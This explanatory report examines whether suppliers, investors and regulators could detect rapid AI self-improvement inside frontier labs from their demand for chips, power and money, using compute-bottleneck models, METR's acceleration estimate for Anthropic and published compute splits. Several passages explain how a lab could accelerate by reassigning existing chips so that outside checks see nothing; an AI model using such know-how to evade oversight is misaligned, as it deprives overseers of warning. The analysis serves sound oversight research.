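# Could outsiders detect rapid self-improvement inside an AI lab from its demand for chips, power and money?

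## What an outside observer would be looking for

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their main input is compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI, which engineers measure in operations, chip-hours or megawatts. Training builds a model, and inference runs it, either for paying customers (external inference) or for the lab's own staff and research agents (internal inference). A lab's compute allocation is how it divides its chips among these uses.

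Most labs get their chips, electricity and capital from other companies. If a lab's AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the lab might want more of all three, and its suppliers might notice. This process is popularly called recursive self-improvement, but some labs use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement and others only for fully autonomous work, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). An outside observer would do better to look for internal acceleration, meaning a large, sustained rise in a lab's rate of AI progress caused by AI systems doing its research, however much supervision those systems still need.

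Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips (the numbers are invented). In January, 5,000 of them run its research agents, which are AI systems that write code and run experiments. The agents do this work well, and by June the lab has moved another 20,000 chips to them from serving customers and from a training run it postponed. The lab now progresses twice as fast as before. In July it asks its chip supplier to deliver an order early. It also tells investors that research spending will exceed the plan, and sends a state official a risk assessment with a paragraph about internal use of its models.

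Each of the three now has a piece of evidence with an ordinary explanation. Growing labs often want chips early and overspend, and a paragraph about internal use doesn't have to include a number. None of them can see the most important fact, that the lab moved 20,000 chips to different work in June.

A warning is also of little use if it arrives after independence, the point at which suppliers, investors and officials can no longer slow or stop the lab by withholding what it needs. Before then, a supplier can restrain the lab by delaying a delivery, and an investor can do so by holding back money.

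### Automation, progress and demand

Research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, can rise steeply while progress rises much less. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to company figures in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Anthropic cautioned that these figures probably overstate the true gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), tried to estimate how much eight times the code raises a researcher's total output. He concluded that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. He noted that some of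 his colleagues disagree.

Doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing an experiment and three days waiting for the chips to run it. If an agent makes the writing eight times faster, the cycle shrinks from 5 days to 3.25, so experiments finish about 1.5 times as often.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with earlier kinds. On three measures of capability, the reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then a trend roughly two to three times as steep. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. A new training method and heavier use of inference arrived in the same few months as the steeper trend, but an observer who saw only the trend could easily have credited it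 to AI doing research.

Demand for resources can also soar for a third set of reasons, chiefly customer growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold on an annualised basis in the first part of 2026. More customers need more inference, and their payments fund more chips. At these growth rates, it is not unusual for a lab to double its chip order in a year.

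A resource signal is a change in a lab's use of chips, power, cloud capacity or capital that someone outside the lab can observe. It is direct evidence of demand but only indirect evidence of progress. The hardest case for an observer is software-only acceleration, in which better algorithms, data and training methods speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. The lab's suppliers might then see no resource signal.

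### Who sees what

What each outside party knows follows mostly from its business with the lab.

| Party | What it sees as a matter of course | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders, chip types, delivery dates, requests to speed up | What the chips do after delivery; often, which lab will use chips that a cloud provider buys |
| Cloud provider | Capacity the lab reserves and uses, power draw, requests for more | The purpose of most jobs; chips the lab owns or rents elsewhere |
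| Electricity utility | Requests for grid connections, a site's metered load | Which models run there, and for whom; power that the site generates for itself |
| Investor | Revenue, cash, spending plans, what management chooses to explain | Detailed compute allocation; the abilities of unreleased models, unless management discloses them |
| Regulator | The safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports that the law requires | The lab's rate of progress; most of what suppliers know |

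The rows for the cloud provider and the utility are based on how those businesses ordinarily work, and a particular contract can let them see more or less. The evidence for the chip maker is more direct. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting from frontier labs to the leading hardware vendors on how much research AI does or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments.

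Regulators have recently gained a partial view of what labs do internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only internally. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that neither law has a mechanism for proactively checking that labs follow their own plans. The essay compares this to requiring companies to publish financial statements in a country without auditors. An official may therefore have a document about a lab's internal use of its models but no way to check it against how the lab uses its chips.

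### Too large to hide, or already in place

One position holds that the resources are too large to hide, so an observer can watch for a few very large purchases. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If we assume that each processor draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them would draw 150 megawatts, about the average draw of 125,000 American homes. Building such a site takes a chip maker, builders, a source of power and a great deal of money. A lab that found its agents could turn compute into progress would also have a strong reason to buy more, and to pay extra for speed. METR's staff had thought that a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs,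 because research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text.

The opposing view is that the chips are already in place and outsiders can't see how they are used. A lab that owns or rents 100,000 processors for training and customers can turn some of them over to research agents without ordering more. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that the year's gains in reasoning had come largely without larger training runs. Efficiency gains also let a lab do more with the same chips. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims that its newer model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. If cost tracks compute, which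 it does only roughly, a lab could run three times as many such tasks on the chips it already has. But some economic models of research imply that acceleration may need much more compute for experiments than a lab can free up.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since people on both sides can accept that outsiders can see a data centre but not the jobs running inside it. The open questions are how much additional compute an acceleration needs and how much of that a lab could get by reassigning chips it already has.

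### Research automation in late 2026

Most public evidence about automation inside the labs comes from the labs. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented one October report on their efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look". Anthropic has published some of the most specific figures, grading its research and development on an automation scale from Epoch AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it end to end from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. In February Claude led less than 1% of the work, according to *2027* (therandomarchivist), a personal blog that relays the company's figures.

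That is a fast climb, but the index measures shares of work, not speed, and Anthropic noted in its September post on the pace of AI development that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The company was more cautious about speed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, summarised by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered further improvement in the models. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's February report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

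OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. By August, as therandomarchivist relays, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Such figures on internal inference are rare, but converting this one into a number of chips would require knowing how much compute an agent-workday takes.

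According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI. In one of OpenAI's tests, according to therandomarchivist, the model rewrote the training process of a small language model and cut its training time by an average of 42.87%. The test used short experiments on an H100 processor. The result is evidence that the model is skilled at one part of AI development, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI as a whole is moving.

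The best evidence on that question concerns Anthropic, where METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November they published their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR roughly estimated that AI use accounted for 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true increase in the rate were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The 1.9-fold estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, or too low if automation is still adding speed.

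This does not flatly contradict Anthropic's statement in August, because METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the rate would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is less than double. METR nevertheless judged that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

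Staff estimates were much higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR also heard that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions were likely to grow soon.

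If METR is right, modest internal acceleration is already under way at one lab, and informed outsiders did not predict it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From public models alone, an observer could have concluded that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a company report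 in the coming weeks.

One unredacted finding bears directly on chips, power and money. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This does not prove that Anthropic made progress on a fixed stock of chips, because its training compute may have kept growing at its usual pace. But an observer who waited for training compute to grow faster than usual could have missed a doubling in the rate of progress. The finding also excludes the compute that Anthropic's research agents used. METR had access to the company's spending on agent inference over time, but none of the outside parties in the table routinely receives that kind of record.

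## How much extra computing power faster self-improvement would need

Whether an acceleration would show in a lab's orders depends first on what kind of work AI has taken over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the training of models and the techniques that get more out of a trained one. This loop could drive a software-only acceleration. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

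| Loop | Main delay | What it draws on outside the lab | Rough odds that the loop alone could keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | Little beyond the chips the lab already controls and the power to run them | 50% |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | Chip designers, toolmakers and factories, in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | 65% |
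| Chip production | Building new factories: years | Mining, construction, energy and much of the rest of industry | 80% |

The odds are Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's own very rough estimates, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The chip production loop would be hard for outsiders to miss because it would involve new factories and mines. The chip technology loop would run largely inside the suppliers, so they would know about it. But the three researchers expect the software loop, which needs the least from anyone outside the lab, to come first, because the work is entirely virtual and labs can generate the data for automating it themselves.

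Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add a financial loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute makes the next models more capable. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within single firms. It draws on investors, chip makers and utilities at the same time, and would do so even if AI systems did no research.

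### What a fixed stock of chips allows

In the software loop a lab gains research labour but no chips. How much faster it can go depends on whether labour can stand in for compute, and economists have a standard formula for that kind of question. Call the compute available for experiments K, and research labour, human or artificial, L. Together they produce a research input F:

F = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

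The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the start. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so it is 1 when r is 0. When r is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

When K = L = 1, F is also 1. If labour then grows while the chips stay fixed, a negative r makes the term L^r shrink. At r = −1, for example, a hundred times the labour reduces L^r to 1/100. In the limit only the compute term remains, so F cannot exceed a^(1/r). If a = 0.5, that ceiling is 2 for r = −1, 4 for r = −0.5 and 32 for r = −0.2.

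Davidson calculates such ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treating F as the pace of software progress. The table below also gives the speed-up for smaller amounts of labour. The last column shows how much experiment compute a lab would need, as a multiple of what it has now, to make software progress ten times as fast with a hundred times the labour.

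| r | Elasticity | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour | Experiment compute for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 5.3 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.5 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 2.1 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | no increase |

The rows differ little for small speed-ups but a great deal for a tenfold one. If METR's figures are right, AI has multiplied Anthropic's rate of progress by about 1.6. On a fixed stock of chips, that would take four times the labour at r = −1 and about 2.6 times at r = 0, so an observer could infer almost nothing from it about which row a lab is in. No row requires additional chips for experiments at this speed-up.

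### AI researchers run on chips too

The analysis so far has assumed that research labour needs no computing power, but AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a lab's research labour as its human staff plus the number of AI researchers it can run. That number rises with the chips assigned to inference and with software efficiency.

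The hypothetical lab moved 20,000 chips to its research agents, which already had 5,000. If agents do nearly all the research labour, L rises fivefold. With experiment compute unchanged, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 at r = −1 and 2.2 at r = 0. The doubling assumed for that lab is therefore roughly what the formula predicts, and the lab did not have to order new chips to achieve it.

With the same models, a hundredfold rise in research labour would take 500,000 chips, five times as many as the lab has. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from better models, which is possible. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates of how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. Those estimates imply that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute. Claude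 Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, a 16-point gain would let the lab get between 11 and 120 times as much effective research labour from the same chips. The underlying data date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks, so a wide range is to be expected. Even an 11-fold increase is more than a lab could easily get by buying chips between the two models' releases.

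Labs also give their agents more chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the number of chips may still have been modest. Outsiders learned of the change because OpenAI mentioned it in a launch post.

Because the agents run on chips, additional compute can give a lab both more AI researchers and more compute for experiments. If the lab doubles its stock of chips and divides the new ones in the same way as the old, K and the number of AI researchers both double. The formula has constant returns to scale (2^r factors out of the bracket), so F also doubles for any r. The ceilings in the table apply only to a lab that adds labour without adding compute for experiments.

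This result is a little weaker if people still do some of the research. If they supply half the research labour, doubling all the chips raises L by half and multiplies F by about 1.7 in every row. Doubling research input may also less than double progress, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power of 1 or less. With a power of 0.5, twice the research input gives 1.4 times the progress.

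### Needing chips and wanting them

A lab may not need more chips to accelerate, then, but it would still gain from having them, and each extra chip would add more as its agents became more productive. In the formula, one more unit of experiment compute adds a(F/K)^(1 − r) to research input, or 0.5 at the start. After a hundredfold rise in labour on the same chips, it adds about four times as much at r = −1, six times as much at r = −0.5 and ten times as much at r = 0.

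This supports one part of the claim that an acceleration would be too large to hide, which is that the lab would want to buy more chips. It does not show that the lab would buy them, since it may reassign chips it already has. A lab that already buys every chip it can get can only try to buy more by offering more money or asking for earlier delivery.

The table implies that chip purchases are the best guide to the accelerations that a shortage of chips would have limited anyway. If compute is a severe bottleneck, a lab needs several times its present experiment compute before it can go much faster, and some of that will probably come from outside. A lab with only a mild bottleneck can go several times as fast on the chips it already has, so its purchases may not reveal the acceleration.

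Training compute may be a bottleneck as well as experiments. A 2025 study by Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress has been much greater for very large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who discuss the study, illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, in which C is the capability of a model, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T rises as well. A lab in that position could have superb algorithms and still need a larger training run to benefit from them, which might well require a larger data centre. But the pattern may instead have arisen simply because labs kept scaling up, so their researchers looked for algorithms that worked at scale. They might find others if they could no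 longer get more chips.

### What the labs' past spending implies

Nobody has published a direct measurement of the elasticity inside a lab. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from headcount estimates, financial statements, job postings, chip rental prices and Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

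Over that decade compute became far cheaper relative to staff. A lab that minimises its costs should have responded by using much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and should have changed the mix little if it can't. The elasticity is the percentage rise in research compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A value that far above 1 would mean that labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

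Whitfill and Wu then considered that useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do, so that the same chips allow fewer of them. They replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which they calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, so the estimate is best read as zero, which would mean that additional labour achieves nothing without additional experiments.

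One result rules out a serious compute bottleneck, and the other implies an absolute one. There is a statistical reason to distrust the first. If the simpler model were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. The second result rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. A different estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

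I would not average the two numbers, because they are based on different ideas of what an experiment is. Whitfill and Wu also helped write the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, argues that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### The dispute over the ceiling

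Without good data from AI labs, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI researchers pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Davidson converts to r = −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He reports that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from less than 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

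Davidson doubts that such numbers carry over. Most of the estimates measure the effects of a change in the workforce within a year or so, and studies of longer periods find elasticities closer to 1, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around whatever is plentiful. AI systems doing the research might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. The estimates also count workers without accounting for their ability. In a survey he cites of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that bringing every researcher up to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast.

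He also thinks that the argument should count experiments rather than chips, because more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, so under constant returns its research input doubles without any new chips. Abundant labour could stretch the chips further by designing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs as soon as the answer is clear. A lab also needs to find only one route to improvement that isn't limited by chips, and some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need little compute.

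One objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, is that efficiency gains cancel out if useful experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, because the gains enlarge the frontier model as much as the experiment. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence about the world as a whole but weaker evidence about a single lab, which may have kept its number of experiments level by raising its experiment budget along with the cost of its main training run.

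How small an experiment can be is partly an empirical question. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that some results carry over from small runs to large ones, but not that researchers could have discovered the next important method in small runs alone.

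Davidson also argues that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. He expects that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at least ten times as fast, which would rule out r below about −0.3. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate difficulty. Even with plentiful compute, a million researchers working side by side may not achieve what a smaller group could with more time.

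Davidson thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme software-only acceleration, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year. He describes the piece as a rough research note.

The formula itself is also open to doubt. The Forethought note points out that economists typically estimate r where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an acceleration could change it by several orders of magnitude. Applying the formula to past growth shows the problem. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010, or about a millionfold in a decade. Suppose that experiment compute grew as fast and that research labour doubled every year, a thousandfold in all, starting from an even balance. With r = −0.5, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that 10% more compute would raise research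 input by only about 0.3%. Yet labs still spend heavily on chips for research, which would make little sense if the gain were that small.

A defender of the formula can answer by counting only near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown as sharply. The formula then holds up, but its results depend on how large an experiment has to be. I think the table is reasonably reliable for a doubling or tripling of the pace, where the rows nearly agree. The ceilings at the far end of the table are closer to thought experiments, and officials should not rely on a fixed stock of chips to limit progress to four times its present speed.

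### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if labour could replace compute freely, an acceleration would die out if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. Eth and Davidson give a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress slows, but if it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half and progress speeds up. Eth and Davidson define the return to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress keeps accelerating if this number is above 1.

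Eth and Davidson draw mainly on Epoch AI's study of computer vision, which compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. It gave a return of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements these studies miss, such as new capabilities.

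They then roughly halved the estimated return, to between 0.5 and 2, because all these gains came while computing power was growing, and some might not have happened without new hardware. The halving is a judgement, and nobody has measured the effect. The effect matters to an outside observer because a lab whose return is above 1 with growing compute but below 1 without it would have to keep adding chips to keep accelerating. The Forethought report predicts that hardware would not stay fixed once AI could do all of a lab's research. It also warns that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power out of date.

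Cunningham and colleagues also ask, using newer data, when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They find that this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, about 6.5 in the units of the Epoch index. The third is how much each additional index point raises a lab's research effort, which would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

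Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point a model gains on the index now raises staff productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025. A 9% gain per point compounds to roughly fourfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. A self-improvement loop below the threshold can still speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, but it can't keep speeding it up unless other inputs grow.

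The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on the estimates used. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate the paper lists, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year because of all the new agents, the threshold rises to about 23%. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it, along with research in other sectors. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. Part of that growth comes from higher output paying for more research, so outsiders would see money and equipment expanding.

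Information that labs have and outsiders lack would narrow these ranges most. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. To measure how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other, they suggest that labs randomly vary how much of each their teams get. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

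Managers should be asked to estimate the speed-up from a hundred times the labour on fixed chips, rather than twice the labour. For twice the labour, the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.33 at r = −1 and 1.41 at r = 0, which are too close for any manager's guess to tell apart. For a hundred times the labour, it predicts 2 and 10.

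## How labs divide their computing power now, and how much they could redirect

How much compute a lab could free for faster research depends on what its chips do today. The training run that produces a named model is only one use. Before that run, the lab experiments at many scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Staff and research agents use chips for internal inference, and safety researchers use them for tests. Most of the rest serves customers, both paying and free. Some chips sit idle because a job has failed or a researcher is still fixing a bug.

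Labs rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Outsiders have had to work it out from press reports of investor documents and, since January 2026, from the accounts that a few labs have filed before selling shares to the public.

### Estimates of the split

The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, covers OpenAI in 2024. It is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. These put spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two and doubled the $1 billion, which brought research and development to $5 billion, or about 74% of the total. The guess makes little difference, since one year would give 69% and three years 77%. A bigger weakness is that the documents relied on a forecast for the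 last quarter of the year.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, a run on 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $346 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period was about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

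Customers took a larger share in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute that year at roughly half research and development and half inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025 and press reports of $16 billion for all its cloud compute, which together imply a similar research and development share of 56%. These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add a quarter to the total. OpenAI does not control those chips, so it could not redirect them.

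Epoch AI estimated that research used about 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It relied on a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and had a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. That margin implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, bringing the total to $6.8 billion. Epoch AI calls the estimate somewhat speculative, but later figures provide a partial check. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, including about $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Reaching $6.8 billion would require another $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible for a company growing that fast.

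The firmest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free access. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use, compared with at least 51% a year earlier.

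An observer would want to know about a shift of that kind, particularly as it overlaps with the acceleration METR found. Outsiders learned of it months later, because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. The company's spending on research rose about fivefold over the year, but it made the shift without cutting back on paying customers, on whom spending more than doubled.

The filing also doesn't show whether research agents' share is growing, because the 66% combines them with training runs, experiments and safety work. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, doesn't disclose how it decides the split. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they divide their computing power and report it confidentially to governments.

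Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how many operations it took to train each lab's released models, converted these to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. By their estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The error bars are wide, partly because outsiders don't know what fraction of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves. They assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training.

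| Lab and period | Share of compute spending on research and development | Evidence | Most that research compute could grow if customers got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | Press reports of investor documents | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Reported spending | 2 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Press reports of projections | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Company filing | 1.5 times |
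| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | About 79% | Company filing | 1.3 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | About 95% | Company filing | 1.05 times |

These figures are all shares of spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a lab's agents filled those gaps, the lab would get more research from the same allocation, and neither its chip orders nor its accounts would change.

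### How far redirection could go

The last column of the table shows how much a lab's research compute would grow if the lab moved all its other compute to research. If research starts with a share s of the total, it grows by a factor of 1/s. A lab that already uses two thirds of its compute for research could therefore increase research compute by a factor of only 1.5, while a lab that uses 30% could increase it by a factor of 3.3.

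These multiples are small compared with what a very large acceleration might need. According to the formula in the previous section, a tenfold speed-up would need 2.1 times the experiment compute under a mild bottleneck and 5.3 times under a severe one. OpenAI could have come close to 2.1 times in 2025 only by serving no customers, and Anthropic would have reached only 1.5 times in 2026 even by doing the same.

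Taking chips from customers is also expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. To raise research compute by 10%, it would have had to take about a quarter of those customers' compute. If sales had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $4 billion in revenue over six months, and investors would have asked why.

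A growing lab can expand research less noticeably by leaving customers' chips alone and sending new deliveries to research. A fleet that quadruples every year grows by about 41% in three months. If research starts with 66% of the chips and receives all the new ones, it has 1.6 times as much compute by the end of the quarter, which is more than it would have gained by taking all the customers' existing chips instead. Existing customers lose nothing, but the lab can't meet new demand.

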